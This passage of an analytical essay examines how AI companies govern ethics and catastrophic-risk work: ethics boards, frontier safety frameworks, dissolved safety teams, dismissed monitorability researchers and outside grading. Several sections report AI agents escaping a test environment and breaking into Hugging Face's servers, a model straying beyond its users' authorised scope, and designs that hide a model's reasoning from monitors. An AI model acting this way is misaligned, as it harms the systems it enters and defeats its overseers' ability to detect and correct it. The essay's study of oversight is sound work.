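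Under these conditions, ethics staff would struggle to restrict the imaginary research assistant that can help with pathogens. Being better at microbiology makes it a better product, so they could not easily argue that limits would improve it, and a scandal would come too late to prevent harm. They would have to rely on the law, and in 2023 a worried tester would have had little to cite. Now a large developer in California must follow its own published framework for catastrophic risk.

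### What has changed since the interviews

The three studies are partly out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. In the early studies, whoever cared about fairness usually improvised the tests. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist jobs, routine tests and early checks of training data. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. This weakens one of the obstacles, but it rewards people for recording risks rather than reducing them.

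The central complaint, that companies give ethics work a lower priority than other AI development, has lasted longer. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention it, but that count covers the whole period, so we can't use it to judge whether the problem is shrinking. A formal requirement doesn't guarantee a serious review either. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and health care found that companies required fairness tests but rarely assigned people with the expertise to run them. Elsewhere, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A model that fails one measure will often pass another, as the earlier proofs about fairness showed.

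Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. They know the subject well, but they are assessing an industry that includes their employer.

### How far to trust the interviews

The studies had about 25 participants each, enough to discover how an obstacle works but far too few to estimate how common it is. It is also unclear which way the samples are biased, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk and people who fear for their jobs may be less willing. The findings may not apply outside the United States either, since only nine of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia.

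The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ahlawat and colleagues took some of their framework from the other two. All three studies also kept names confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the same people or companies appear in more than one study.

Almost all the evidence also comes from ethics staff, many of whom admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. A product manager might have rejected a proposal because it was poor, or because the team had already fixed the problem in another way. To learn more about product teams, Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about their ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. This fits the interviews, but the sample was tiny and drawn from acquaintances.

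The biggest gap in the three studies is that none matched companies where ethics reviews changed products with similar companies where they did not, so the studies cannot establish which obstacle matters most. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. But that figure would include an auditor whose clients implemented 49 out of 50 recommendations. Companies could collect a more useful figure, the share of serious findings that led to a change before launch. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly suggest recording how often a product update exceeds a fairness limit and the company approves it anyway.

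### Giving an ethics board real power

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups concluded that somebody must be able to stop an AI system altogether. They wanted that power to exist at several levels of a company, and they did not want other considerations to overrule it. A company could give the power to an ethics board, a group inside or outside the company whose task is to keep its conduct ethical. Google's short-lived external council was a weak example of such a board.

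A board's powers can range from giving advice to blocking a release or choosing some of the company's directors. If a board could block the launch, the scientist would have much less need to persuade the product team, which could no longer keep the disputed function just by refusing to give way. But if the board first saw the product in week 12, it would have to choose between an expensive delay and a hurried approval. To avoid that choice, it would need to review the plan before the company trained the model, and again before release.

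Whether a decision is binding depends on its legal basis. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, relies on a contract. If a company breaks such a contract, a court will usually award compensation rather than force it to obey. Anthropic instead used company law, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. Such rights are easier to enforce but less direct, since the trust chooses the people who oversee the managers and does not approve individual models.

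A board's voting rule affects how easily it can stop a release. If a nine-member board needs a two-thirds majority to stop a release, six members must object, but if it needs that majority to approve one, four objectors are enough to stop it. There is a good case for the second rule when a model could contribute to mass casualties. The board would also need the right to call an emergency meeting without the company's permission.

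Outside members of an ethics board who have fixed terms and other sources of income can object at less risk to their careers than employees can. The company should not be able to remove them because it dislikes a decision, and it can protect them further by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance, as Meta did. The board also needs technical, legal and ethical expertise, and enough time to use it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that met officially twice a year. A board on that schedule would face about 225 cases at each meeting if it had to review the more than 450 sensitive cases that Microsoft handled in twelve months. A part-time board would therefore have to review only the most dangerous releases or hire full-time staff.

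Outsiders are more independent but have poorer access to information. A company can leave out a bad result, send it late or hide it in a long document. An internal board can ask colleagues informally, but managers can close it whenever they like. An external board could narrow the gap by sending a member to project meetings, commissioning its own tests and checking the managers' account against those of auditors and employees. A written right to see test results would also help, since it would survive a reorganisation that removed the board's informal contacts. Employees who bring bad news to the board would still be taking a risk, so they would need a confidential channel and protection from dismissal.

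A board can do little about performance measures by itself. Its members may have no stake in the launch, but the product team does, which gives the team a reason to show the board only its best results. According to Stanford HAI, some of the people Ali interviewed suggested bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. The company would have to pay for these bonuses and decide which cancellations deserved them, but they would reward the manager in the $2 million example for restraint.

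Few companies are likely to accept a board that can stop their most valuable products. An advisory board still has some influence, because it can publish its advice or its members can resign. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. Even legal authority is not always enough. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

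## Whether catastrophic-risk teams and frameworks have fared better

OpenAI's directors controlled a non-profit whose charter was about AGI and put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Their defeat in 2023 was therefore a defeat for oversight designed with catastrophic risk in mind, rather than for an ethics board in the usual sense. It is only one case, and the directors never publicly accused Altman of a specific safety failure. Since then, the largest developers have written much more detailed rules for dangerous models and hired safety teams, whose main task is to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. If this work is better protected than ethics work, the difference should show when a rule or a team obstructs a launch.

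### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities found in its most advanced models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to write one. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, but most work in much the same way.

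The framework names a threat, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has to act. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, the framework calls for specific safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft of its weights. Somebody must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

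Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist turned AI policy researcher, calls such promises "if-then commitments". They are attractive because people can agree on one without agreeing about the future of AI. A manager who doubts that any model will ever be able to help a terrorist gives up little by promising safeguards for one that can.

### The pathogen model under OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directly covers models like the imaginary research assistant that can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. Biological and chemical weapons are one of three categories of danger OpenAI tracks, along with cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

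A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give a novice with only basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering itself with the right equipment.

The testers would start with a version of the assistant that does not refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. They could then ask it to find the errors in laboratory protocols and have biologists grade the answers. The most direct test is a human uplift trial, which measures how much the model improves people's performance. Suppose 100 volunteers with basic training try to plan how to grow a harmless stand-in organism, and half of them are allowed to use the assistant. If 5 of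 the 50 without it succeed and 15 of the 50 with it do, the assistant has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, give or take about 15.

Such trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of the nine AI companies it grades had run one on the flagship model under review. Companies therefore rely mostly on question sets and expert opinion, which show what a model knows but not how much it could help a novice.

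If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI can treat a model as High without proof that it has reached that level. In July 2025 it did so in biology for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It added a system that screens conversations about biology and blocks dangerous answers.

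The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reads one report on the model's abilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them.

This settles several points that Google's and Microsoft's ethics documents left open. The testers know that they are looking for correct answers to malicious questions and, at least roughly, how much help is too much. The assistant's benefits to medical research also cannot exempt it from safeguards, because the High threshold does not depend on how useful the assistant is.

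The framework also leaves the meaning of "meaningful" and "sufficiently" to judgement. It does not specify whether an uplift of 5 percentage points is meaningful or whether it would take 35, and the trial above could not have distinguished between the two. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They can also relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to announce such a change and to keep its own protection stronger than the rival's.

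### No trigger for discrimination

If an employer used the same model to shortlist applicants, and it favoured men as strongly as the imaginary recruitment tool did, the bias would not reach any threshold in OpenAI's framework, however many employers used the model. Silva and Oduro, drawing on a 2026 report by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, find the same omission in most frameworks. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for a model that puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing, employment or the courts.

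They report two exceptions. NVIDIA, which develops models as well as chips, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes harm, such as discriminatory outcomes, from ordinary use without malicious intent.

A company could defend leaving discrimination out of its catastrophic-risk framework on the grounds that the framework is for sudden and irreversible disasters and other policies cover discrimination. That is reasonable if the other policies have equal force, but version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard let a team release a product that missed its fairness targets. Discrimination can also be measured. A rule that a developer must retrain any model whose selection rates differ between groups by more than five percentage points would be easier to apply than a threshold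 of "meaningful" help to a novice.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Keeping that promise would have been very expensive. Anthropic removed it in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

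Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The strength of this argument depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from other developers, which nobody has measured. Suppose two companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a combined risk of about 4 per cent. If one pauses, the risk falls to 2 per cent, unless the other takes over its customers and engineers and becomes more reckless. The pause raises the combined risk only if the rival's risk rises above about 4 per cent. That could happen, but Anthropic would have to show that it was likely, and its original promise assumed that it wouldn't happen, or at least accepted the risk that it would.

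The Future of Life Institute's reviewers severely criticized the change, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Some of these companies now make their restraint depend on what their competitors do. If three companies each promise to pause unless a rival carries on, all three can carry on without breaking their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of a collective slowdown, but they have not defined what would start or end it, and neither has offered to stop first.

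Anthropic's revision resembles Google's 2025 withdrawal of its weapons pledge. Each company replaced an unconditional rule with a judgement it would make when the time came. California's SB 53 would not prevent this kind of change, but would require the company to justify it publicly.

Still, the new policy has some advantages over the old one. The reviewers judged it the most detailed of the frameworks they read. It commits Anthropic to report regularly on the risks from its models, and to have outsiders review these reports and its compliance with its own procedures. The public will know more about the dangers Anthropic finds, but will have less assurance than under the old policy that it will stop when it finds one.

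### A release that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that catastrophic-risk teams and frameworks have fared better comes from OpenAI. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. An agent with this fault, if asked to repair one program, might also log in to a system it had not been told to use.

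This was a harder test of authority than Microsoft's repair of its face classifier, because OpenAI gave up the launch of its newest model in a market where a few months matter. Someone inside the company found a problem, and its leaders acted on it before it reached the public.

The case does not show that the framework made OpenAI withhold the model. OpenAI's agents had already caused a public scandal in July, when they escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Another incident would have been very damaging, so OpenAI had reason to withhold the model whatever the framework required. Outsiders also cannot tell which test the model failed, how badly it failed, or who made the final decision. If OpenAI later releases the model, it would help to know what changed in the meantime.

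### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023–2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the team published its first results that December, describing a method that might let humans supervise such systems.

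In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Ethics teams that have to plead with engineers for their time have a similar problem, although few were ever promised a fifth of a company's computing power.

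OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, resigned in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely, and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its members.

OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to explain its mission to staff and the public. The team had six or seven members and did not test models, so it was a safety team only in a loose sense. OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, describing this as a routine reorganisation, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that some of the researchers responsible for safeguards at leading laboratories publicly quit within a week that month.

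OpenAI's Preparedness team mattered most for the framework because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company was simplifying its structure before listing on the stock market, and Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests".

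OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that this division of responsibilities is not in dispute. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams responsible for each subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides mainly disagree about whether specialists in separate groups who report to one executive still count as a team.

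The answer matters because some dangers span more than one subject. Suppose a model knows slightly too little biology to reach the threshold, but is good enough at hacking to steal the missing data from a laboratory. The biologists and the security specialists could each pass it. A central team might notice the combination, and so might Jain if both groups send her enough detail. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI has not published enough about how the groups work together for outsiders to judge.

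### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI staff used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Newer designs could let a model reason for longer while writing less down, which would take away one of the few ways to detect hidden aims in a model.

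The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In August, Balesni and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni had OpenAI's permission to discuss the subject, and he sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Korbak meanwhile worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and complained internally that METR might not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

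On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on design secrets. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats with him on the messaging app Signal were set to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three.

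OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had made public. The company said it had not dismissed them, or anyone else, for raising concerns, and it agreed with them that the whole industry needs to commit to keeping models open to monitoring.

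The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt also denies having been the source. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the reason was how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, though she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to it. A spokeswoman then told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

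Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. A leak had taken place, and model designs are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. The researchers had criticised the company in public without losing their jobs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, takes their side, but he quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. But OpenAI has not specified what information any of them mishandled, and its explanation of Wang's dismissal is hard to follow. A written finding, checked by someone independent of the managers involved, could settle much of this, but OpenAI prefers to keep employment matters private.

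The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable, since employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot be sure they are following it. The company had dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

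### Meta and Virtue AI

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that sold automated red teaming and other security tools to companies using AI. Four months later, Meta was letting them go. Asianet Newsable, citing Semafor, reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed "clashing work styles" and said the company's AI lab remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

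Four months is barely enough time to learn how a large company tests its models, let alone to change how it does so. Nobody has reported a dispute over a particular danger, so a hire that didn't work out is as plausible an explanation as a retreat from safety. The departure is still a loss, because Meta had dismissed many of its risk reviewers less than a year earlier and now has to find this expertise elsewhere.

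| Team or group | Date | Outcome | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Leaders lost, team dissolved, staff reassigned | Safety work spread across research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Leader lost, team dissolved, staff reassigned | No detailed reason |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Team dissolved, staff reassigned | Routine reorganisation |
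| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 | Work divided by subject; OpenAI denies that the team is gone | Streamlining |
| OpenAI, three safety researchers | October 2026 | Staff dismissed | Mishandled sensitive information (they deny it) |
| Meta, Virtue AI hires | October 2026 | Staff let go | Clashing work styles |

### How outsiders grade the companies

The *AI Safety Index* is the latest broad attempt to compare companies from outside. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against a fixed standard, not against one another, and could decide how to weight each indicator.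 The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

Existential safety, one of the six areas, covered a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Safety framework | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | C |
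| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The gap between the first two columns of grades is more informative than the ranking. Anthropic explains fairly well what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, but the reviewers thought no company had a credible plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. Even the top three scored above F mainly because of their research and their support for outside scientists. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A developer may discover that a model is planning something dangerous and still not know how to change its goals through training.

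The reviewers also criticised the frameworks in ways that resemble complaints about ethics principles. The thresholds are rarely numerical, independent audits are rare, and it is often unclear who can stop a release. The reviewers could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes, and they found no defined decision-maker at xAI. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished testing a model only after employees had been using it widely for some time, so employees may have been exposed to dangers that no independent tester had looked for.

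These grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A more lenient panel might have given Cs instead of Ds. The ranking of the companies depends less on the panel's strictness, but it does depend on what they publish, so a company that does good work in secret would get a bad grade. The institute also had to assume that official reports were truthful.

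Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, as it does, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit when the customer is a bank that wants a cautious chatbot, but it is much weaker for the research assistant, because someone who wanted help with a pathogen could download the weights and remove the safeguards.

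The previous edition, in December 2025, also gave only Ds and Fs for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025). The July grades came too early to reflect the attack on Hugging Face, the reorganisation of Preparedness or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Were ethics teams singled out?

Companies have broken up safety teams as well as ethics teams, which suggests they did not cut the ethics teams because they considered bias unimportant. OpenAI has described catastrophic risk as central to its mission since 2018, yet it dissolved three such teams in less than two years and then divided up the work of a fourth. Most staff usually kept their jobs but no longer shared a manager, as happened to ethics staff at Microsoft and Meta. Google's transfer of DeepMind's responsibility team also affected both safety and ethics researchers.

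Senior departures also suggest that OpenAI had turned against safety, but only weakly, because the company was losing senior people in other roles too. ETV Bharat's list of those who had recently left by August 2026 includes OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, its safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, and Achiam. It also includes the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, whose work was selling and running the products.

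Judging whether oversight teams are unusually fragile requires comparing them with other teams. Mission Alignment lasted about 17 months. If OpenAI reorganised half of its teams every year, a typical team would have a 62 per cent chance of disappearing within that time, and the loss of Mission Alignment would be little evidence of unusual fragility. If it reorganised only a tenth of them, the chance would be 14 per cent, and losing several oversight teams in a row would look deliberate. No company has published its reorganisation rate. Most of the examples involving safety teams also come from OpenAI, so they may reflect that company more than the industry.

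On this evidence, internal oversight in general seems fragile, since companies have cut other oversight teams as well as ethics teams. Ethics teams may still have been easier to cut than safety teams. Twitter dismissed almost its entire ethics team at once, and no large developer is known to have done the same to a safety team. This may be because companies need safety staff to run the tests in their frameworks, and some of that testing is now backed by law.

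The frameworks have also corrected some weaknesses of the ethics principles. They cover the dangers that Google's and Microsoft's early documents missed, and they include imperfect tests for dangerous abilities. They have done much less to change who has authority over releases. The executives who want to release a model usually also decide whether it is safe enough, and they can rewrite the framework if they dislike the result.

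Bringing in outside evaluators, whose careers don't depend on the company, could help with this, and both leading companies have started to. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems similar to what its own employees have, and OpenAI has run a trial with METR and Redwood Research. But outside evaluators still depend on the company for access. According to the Hindustan Times report, Anthropic told its employees not to share the designs of its models, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could publish.

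## The objection that existential risk is the wrong standard

Outside evaluators such as METR mostly look for the dangers named in the companies' frameworks, which are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Some critics think these are the wrong dangers to put first, and that extinction is a strange standard for judging work meant to help someone who applies for a job or needs a nurse. They object that existential risk is too speculative, that focusing on it takes money and attention from people AI already harms, or that the harms ethics work tries to reduce could build up into a catastrophe. One of these objections could be wrong while another is right. Critics who make the last one accept that existential risk is a serious concern, and argue that fairness work helps to prevent it.

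### Too speculative to judge present work by

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) object that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are not based on any record of past cases. They quote Yudkowsky himself, who accepts that nobody can "consult actuarial statistics" about AI as one can about asteroid strikes. Present harms are much better documented. In one preliminary study they cite, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender.

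The critics also want governments to treat existential threats consistently. Nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections might threaten humanity too, so it would be hard for a government to defend halting AI research for fear of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons. This argument assumes that these threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. That assumption is open to the critics' own objection, because history contains pandemics and nuclear near misses but no human extinction from which to calculate a rate.

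Jecker and colleagues contrast existential risk with worries such as bias, citing a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which 58 per cent said that AI tools can entrench bias in data. The poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is weak evidence of how those scientists would rank the risk of extinction.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined forecasts of existential risk from AI. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, each read by at least two of the three researchers. Many papers offered precise numbers with little support. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another speculated that language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Almost none discussed the conditions these forecasts depend on, such as chip supply,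 investment and politics.

The review left out blogs, books and preprints, where much of this debate takes place, so it may have missed the best arguments along with the worst. The search also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack is weak evidence about extinction, but it was a real loss of control that investigators could study from logs.

Speculative numbers matter because a policy can depend on them. Suppose a $2 million test would halve the chance that the research assistant contributes to an outbreak that kills a million people. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 without the test, the test saves an expected 50 lives at $40,000 each. If it is 1 in 10 million, each life saved costs $40 million, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else. An expert's guess is a poor basis for choosing between these probabilities. A human uplift trial could improve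 on the guess, although it would not measure how many novices want to start an outbreak. No comparable trial exists for extinction by a superintelligent machine, so the objection is much stronger there.

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, question whether machines more intelligent than humans are possible. They argue that the idea reduces consciousness and intelligence to the workings of matter, a reduction that many philosophers of mind dispute. Much of the danger remains even if they are right. The research assistant could correct a dangerous laboratory protocol without understanding it in the philosophers' sense, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were conscious.

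Jecker and colleagues ask for a wider view that takes existential risk seriously alongside present harms, AI's possible benefits and other global threats. This seems right, and it means that fairness work does not have to reduce catastrophic risk to be justified. If a biased score keeps a patient out of a care programme, the patient has a good complaint regardless of the probability of extinction.

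### Does the topic divert resources and serve the industry?

Talent, money and attention are limited, so using them to prevent extinction might take them away from work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a well-known version in 2024. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, Gebru and Torres trace the AI safety movement to seven overlapping ideologies, and trace those to the eugenics movement and its ideas about intelligence. The seven include effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

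An idea's origins do not show whether it is true. A pathogen would be just as deadly if everyone who had warned about it held disreputable views. The history is more relevant to priorities, because some people in the field do rank present harms far below extinction. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once we are all extinct the other issues "cease to even matter". Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favours moving resources from problems such as global poverty to preventing existential risk. A consistent longtermist would therefore aim for some diversion of resources, though this does not show whether funders have acted on that view.

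Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives protect themselves by pointing to enormous future dangers. In his view, these dangers make discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggest that only the makers of AI can control it. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, he compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. In September of that year, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

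The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which politicians took a frightening warning seriously and separately gave in to lobbying. He himself thinks a secret agreement is less likely than opportunism. Talk of catastrophe has not always led to voluntary rules. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a California bill drafted with help from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The bill would have imposed mandatory safety tests and legal liability on developers, which is hard to explain if the aim was to avoid regulation. The governor vetoed it, but its narrower successor, SB 53, is law. A company can profit from a true warning, so outsiders should check the evidence for it, whatever the company's motive.

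### Public concern and budgets

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the diversion claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones.

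This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers worry less about other things. However, reading headlines in a survey is much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but points out that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

A survey participant can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a funder has to divide a limited budget between them. A foundation that spends $8 million a year on present harms and $2 million on catastrophic risk might decide to split the same $10 million evenly, even while public concern about both keeps rising. Time on a political agenda is also limited. Before the British government's AI summit in 2023, 122 organisations complained in an open letter that industry voices dominated and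 that the government was neglecting the problems of the people these organisations represented. Westerstrand and colleagues cite this letter as a response to the summit's emphasis on existential threats.

New money for safety does not always come from fairness work, though. A donor who cares only about humanity's long-term survival might otherwise have paid for research on asteroids. To find out, someone would have to track the same funders' grants for several years and ask what they would have supported instead. There is also little evidence that companies diverted money directly from fairness to safety. None of the companies that closed or cut an ethics team between 2020 and 2026 said it did so to pay for work on catastrophic risk.

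### What the research literature shows

Published papers are easier to count than budgets, and three studies have used them to examine the relationship between ethics and safety research.

| Study | Papers | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Sorted by keywords and a language model, then mapped who wrote with whom | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp |
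| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 from two ethics conferences and a collection of safety research, up to July 2025 | A language model scored how far each paper dealt with the other field | 95.4% do not engage the other field |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Language models sorted titles and abstracts | Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |

Roytburg and Miller linked two authors if they had written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper in the sample, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. The 83.1 per cent figure describes links between these people, so it misses researchers who use the other field's work without writing papers with its researchers. Just over half of the 4,564 authors counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. One match from each field was enough, so the label is broad, but the fields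 still look less separate than the 83.1 per cent figure alone suggests.

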